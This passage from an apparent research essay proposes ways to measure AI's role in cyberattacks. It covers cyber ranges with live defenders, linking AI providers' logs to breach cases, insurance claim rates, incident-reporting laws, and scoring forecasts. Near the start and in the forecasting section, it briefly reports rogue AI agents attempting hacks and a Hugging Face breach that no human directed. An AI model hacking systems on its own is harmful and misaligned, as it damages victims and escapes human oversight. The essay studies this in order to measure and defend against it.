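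Ordinary logs can sometimes serve the same purpose after the event. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports three attempted hacks by AI agents, found in the records of a public web-scanning service. The agent activity in those records began at least two months before previously reported incidents.

### Ranges with live defenders and matched human teams

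To find out whether tests overstate AI's hacking ability, researchers could run the same cyber range with and without live defenders, using both AI agents and human teams as attackers. The human teams provide a baseline, because defenders make attacks harder for everyone. Suppose an AI agent succeeds in 90% of undefended sessions and human teams succeed in 50%. If defenders cut those rates to 30% and 25%, the agent's lead shrinks from 40 points to five, and the undefended test greatly overstated its advantage. If they cut the rates to 75% and 25%, the lead grows to 50 points. To measure how much AI helps human attackers, researchers would also need to test a group of people working with AI.

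All the attackers should have the same starting access and time limit. The researchers would need about 40 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one. AISI estimates that an expert would take 20 hours on The Last Ones. If each session took that long and professionals earned $60 an hour, 40 lone human attackers would cost $48,000. The defenders would probably cost more, because they would have to staff sessions against every group of attackers.

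Existing trials each cover part of this design. Balassone and colleagues included defenders, but these were AI models. Lin and colleagues compared AI with professionals on a live network whose staff let the attacks continue. In November 2026, Tracebit, which sells decoys, described an automated range that scores whether a deception technique stops an AI agent or only slows it down. Such a range makes it easy to repeat an experiment many times, but doesn't show what a human security team would do with the warning.

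It would be worth recording how quickly defenders respond as well as the result. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an exercise in which an AI assistant cut a security team's average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, and its fastest lasted just over five. A team that noticed the intrusion at the start and took eight hours to respond would interrupt the median run but be too late to stop the fastest.

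Defenders in a trial know that someone will attack them, so they are likely to be more alert than usual. Researchers can reduce this effect by spreading the attacks over several weeks without announcing the dates, and by adding harmless activity that also sets off alerts. They should also vary the order of human and AI attackers, since a team that has defended the same network ten times will know its weak points.

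### Provider logs linked to responders' cases

Linking AI companies' logs to incident responders' cases would give a much better estimate of how many breaches involve AI. The responders would draw a random sample of all their cases, whether or not they suspected AI, and send each AI company technical traces such as file fingerprints and the times of the intrusion. Each company would say only whether it had found a match. The sample needs to be random because checking only suspicious cases would test responders' suspicions without measuring how common AI use is.

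The matches provide a minimum. To estimate the true share, researchers also need to know how many attackers use the participating companies' models and how often a search finds a user who is there:

**Share of breaches using AI = share matched ÷ (share of AI users on participating services × share of those users the search finds)**

Suppose 40 of 500 cases match, or 8%. If half of the attackers who use AI do so through participating companies, and the search finds 60% of them, the true share of cases involving AI is about 27% (8% ÷ 0.3). If only a quarter use those companies, the share is about 53%. The estimate depends heavily on how many attackers run open-weight models themselves. Decoys that identify an intruder's model could help measure that proportion, at least for autonomous agents.

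There are partial precedents. Google already compares its logs with malware from incidents, and Anthropic contributed its findings on attackers' techniques to Verizon's 2026 report. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompt logs that Cisco's security researchers had collected from attackers' machines. Those machines ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so this method can follow an attacker across AI companies' products. Like other files recovered from attackers, the logs probably leave out the most careful attackers.

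For regular sharing, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange that would combine signals from AI companies, cloud platforms and other firms whose services agents use. They also propose a common format for alerts, because companies can't easily match cases if each describes them differently. Confidentiality and commercial interest are likely to be the main obstacles. Victims may not want responders to pass on details of a breach, and an AI company that finds many matches would be producing evidence against its own product. An independent body could reduce the commercial problem by publishing only combined results.

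Even a perfect link wouldn't measure uplift. Comparing matched and unmatched breaches wouldn't either, because attackers who choose AI may be more ambitious or less skilled than those who don't.

### Insurance claims, compulsory reports and victim surveys

Unlabelled totals are most useful when researchers know how many organisations could have been victims. Responders' caseloads lack this denominator, but insurers know how many policies they have sold:

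**Claim rate = claims from incidents in a period ÷ policies in force during that period**

If insurers pooled data on 100,000 policies and 1.5% of policyholders made a claim in a normal year, they would see about 375 claims each quarter. Assuming incidents are independent, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of a little over 20% from one quarter to the next, so they could pick up an increase as large as the 41% median in responders' October caseloads. If only one claim in ten were severe, the smallest detectable rise in severe claims would be about 70%, so severity would take longer to measure.

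Claims often arrive months after an incident, which makes the latest quarter look too quiet. Insurers could correct for this by counting the claims known at a fixed point after each quarter ended, such as 90 days. They would also have to adjust for changes in their contracts. If an insurer raises its deductibles, small claims disappear even though the attacks continue. Stricter security requirements for new customers can also reduce claims without a drop in attacks. Espionage may never lead to a claim, so a flat claim rate is much better evidence about ransomware than about espionage.

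Governments can require organisations to report incidents they would otherwise not disclose. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. Two laws are meant to fill part of this gap.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, set 11 September 2026 as the date from which manufacturers of connected products must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security. Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These reports count exploited products, not victims, so they won't replace a breach total. But they could provide consistent dates for measuring the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation. That time is one of the two columns that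 distinguish the explanation that tests exaggerate AI's abilities from the explanation that something other than hacking skill limits attacks.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires victim organisations in critical sectors to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sets the start date for these duties in a final rule.

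Neither law requires a report to say whether AI was used. The American law does call for a description of the attacker's techniques, so some reports may mention AI, but a count of those mentions would reflect how willing victims were to bring it up. A better form would include a field for whether investigators found evidence of AI use, looked and found none, or did not look. Without the last option, a blank answer could mean either that no AI was used or that nobody checked.

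New reporting duties also make the official count jump even when crime hasn't changed. Researchers can use the figures to measure trends only after reporting has stabilized, so they can't use counts from a duty that began in late 2026 to tell whether attacks rose that autumn.

Repeated surveys avoid this problem if they are large and ask the same questions each time. The Epoch AI and Ipsos polls were too small to detect even a large rise in rare attacks. A survey of businesses would also cover attacks closer to the intrusions that cyber ranges simulate. In the British survey, 3% of businesses had experienced cyber crime other than phishing in the previous year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, the government would need about 5,300 effective responses in each round. Detecting a doubling to 6% would take only about 750.

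A shorter recall period gives faster results but requires a larger sample. If businesses were asked only about the previous three months, about 0.75% would report being victims in a normal quarter. Detecting the same one-third increase, from 0.75% to 1%, would take about 22,000 responses per round. Annual questions would still be enough to test whether AI eventually raises the number of victims.

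### Scoring past forecasts and wording new ones

A dated forecast forces people who favour different explanations to commit themselves before the data arrive. The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

**Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

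Two British government forecasts are specific enough to try to score. In January 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In May 2025, it judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. On the standard scale for British intelligence assessments, "almost certain" means at least 95% and "unlikely" means 25–35%.

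The score for the 2024 forecast depends on what "increase" means. If it means more attacks than before, the main British evidence is against it, because the share of businesses reporting a breach or attack fell from 50% in the 2023/2024 survey to 43% in the survey that ended in December 2025. A 95% forecast would then score a very poor 0.90. If the agency meant more attacks than there would have been without AI, the forecast may well be right, which would give it a nearly perfect score of 0.0025. But nobody can establish that outcome, because Britain without AI was never observed.

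The 2025 forecast has a few weeks left to run, and its result may depend on whether the breach of Hugging Face counts, since no human directed that attack. If it counts, a 30% forecast scores 0.49. If the forecast covers only attacks that somebody intended, the score will be 0.09 unless a criminal or state group achieves the same by the end of December. The forecast was too cautious about what AI could do, but it has been more accurate about what attackers would do with AI, since people approved the important steps in the GTG-1002 campaign and the agents reported in Switzerland mostly used familiar weaknesses.

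Other predictions are too open-ended to score. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that the most advanced attacks will become harder to detect, but gives no date or measure. Murray and colleagues come closer to a testable forecast. In their models, expected harm is well above its October 2025 level once AI can reliably complete every task in the two benchmarks they used. But the models assume that attackers fully adopt the AI, so flat losses could mean either that the models were wrong or that attackers hadn't adopted it.

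A well-worded question leaves as little as possible for anyone to decide afterwards. The table compares three ways to ask about 2027.

| Question | How attribution affects the answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause a major increase in cyberattacks in 2027? | Someone has to decide what AI caused and what counts as major |
| Will security firms attribute at least 500 attacks to AI in 2027? | Firms could reach 500 by looking harder or by using a looser definition |
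| Will claims per 1,000 policies at three named insurers be at least 25% higher for October–December 2027 than for the same months of 2026, counting claims known 90 days after each period ends? | It doesn't, because the claims carry no AI label |

The insurance question needs a rule for cases where an insurer changes its contracts or stops publishing, such as cancelling the question. It also doesn't mention AI, so a rise in claims could have another cause. Forecasters can take AI into account by answering the question twice, first assuming that an open-weight model completes Zero Energy by June 2027 and then assuming that none does. Nobody would have to decide which attacks used AI, because AISI would determine which assumption held and the insurers' figures would resolve the question itself. The difference between the two answers shows how closely a forecaster thinks AI's progress and the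 number of claims are connected, although both could also depend on something else, such as how quickly companies improve their defences.

A further improvement would be to ask separately about the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the success rate and the harm per success, following Murray and colleagues' division of risk. Two people may agree that losses will rise by half but disagree about whether the cause will be more attackers or better attacks.

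The most useful questions are those for which the explanations imply different answers. Suppose someone who believes adoption was slow gives a 70% chance that claims will rise by at least 25%, and someone who believes the tests exaggerate gives a 20% chance. Suppose also that an observer has ruled out the other explanations and thinks these two are equally likely. If claims rise by that much, the observer should give slow adoption a 78% chance (0.7 ÷ 0.9). If they don't, the observer should give exaggerated tests a 73% chance (0.8 ÷ 1.1). If both people had given the same probability, the result would not have changed the observer's view.
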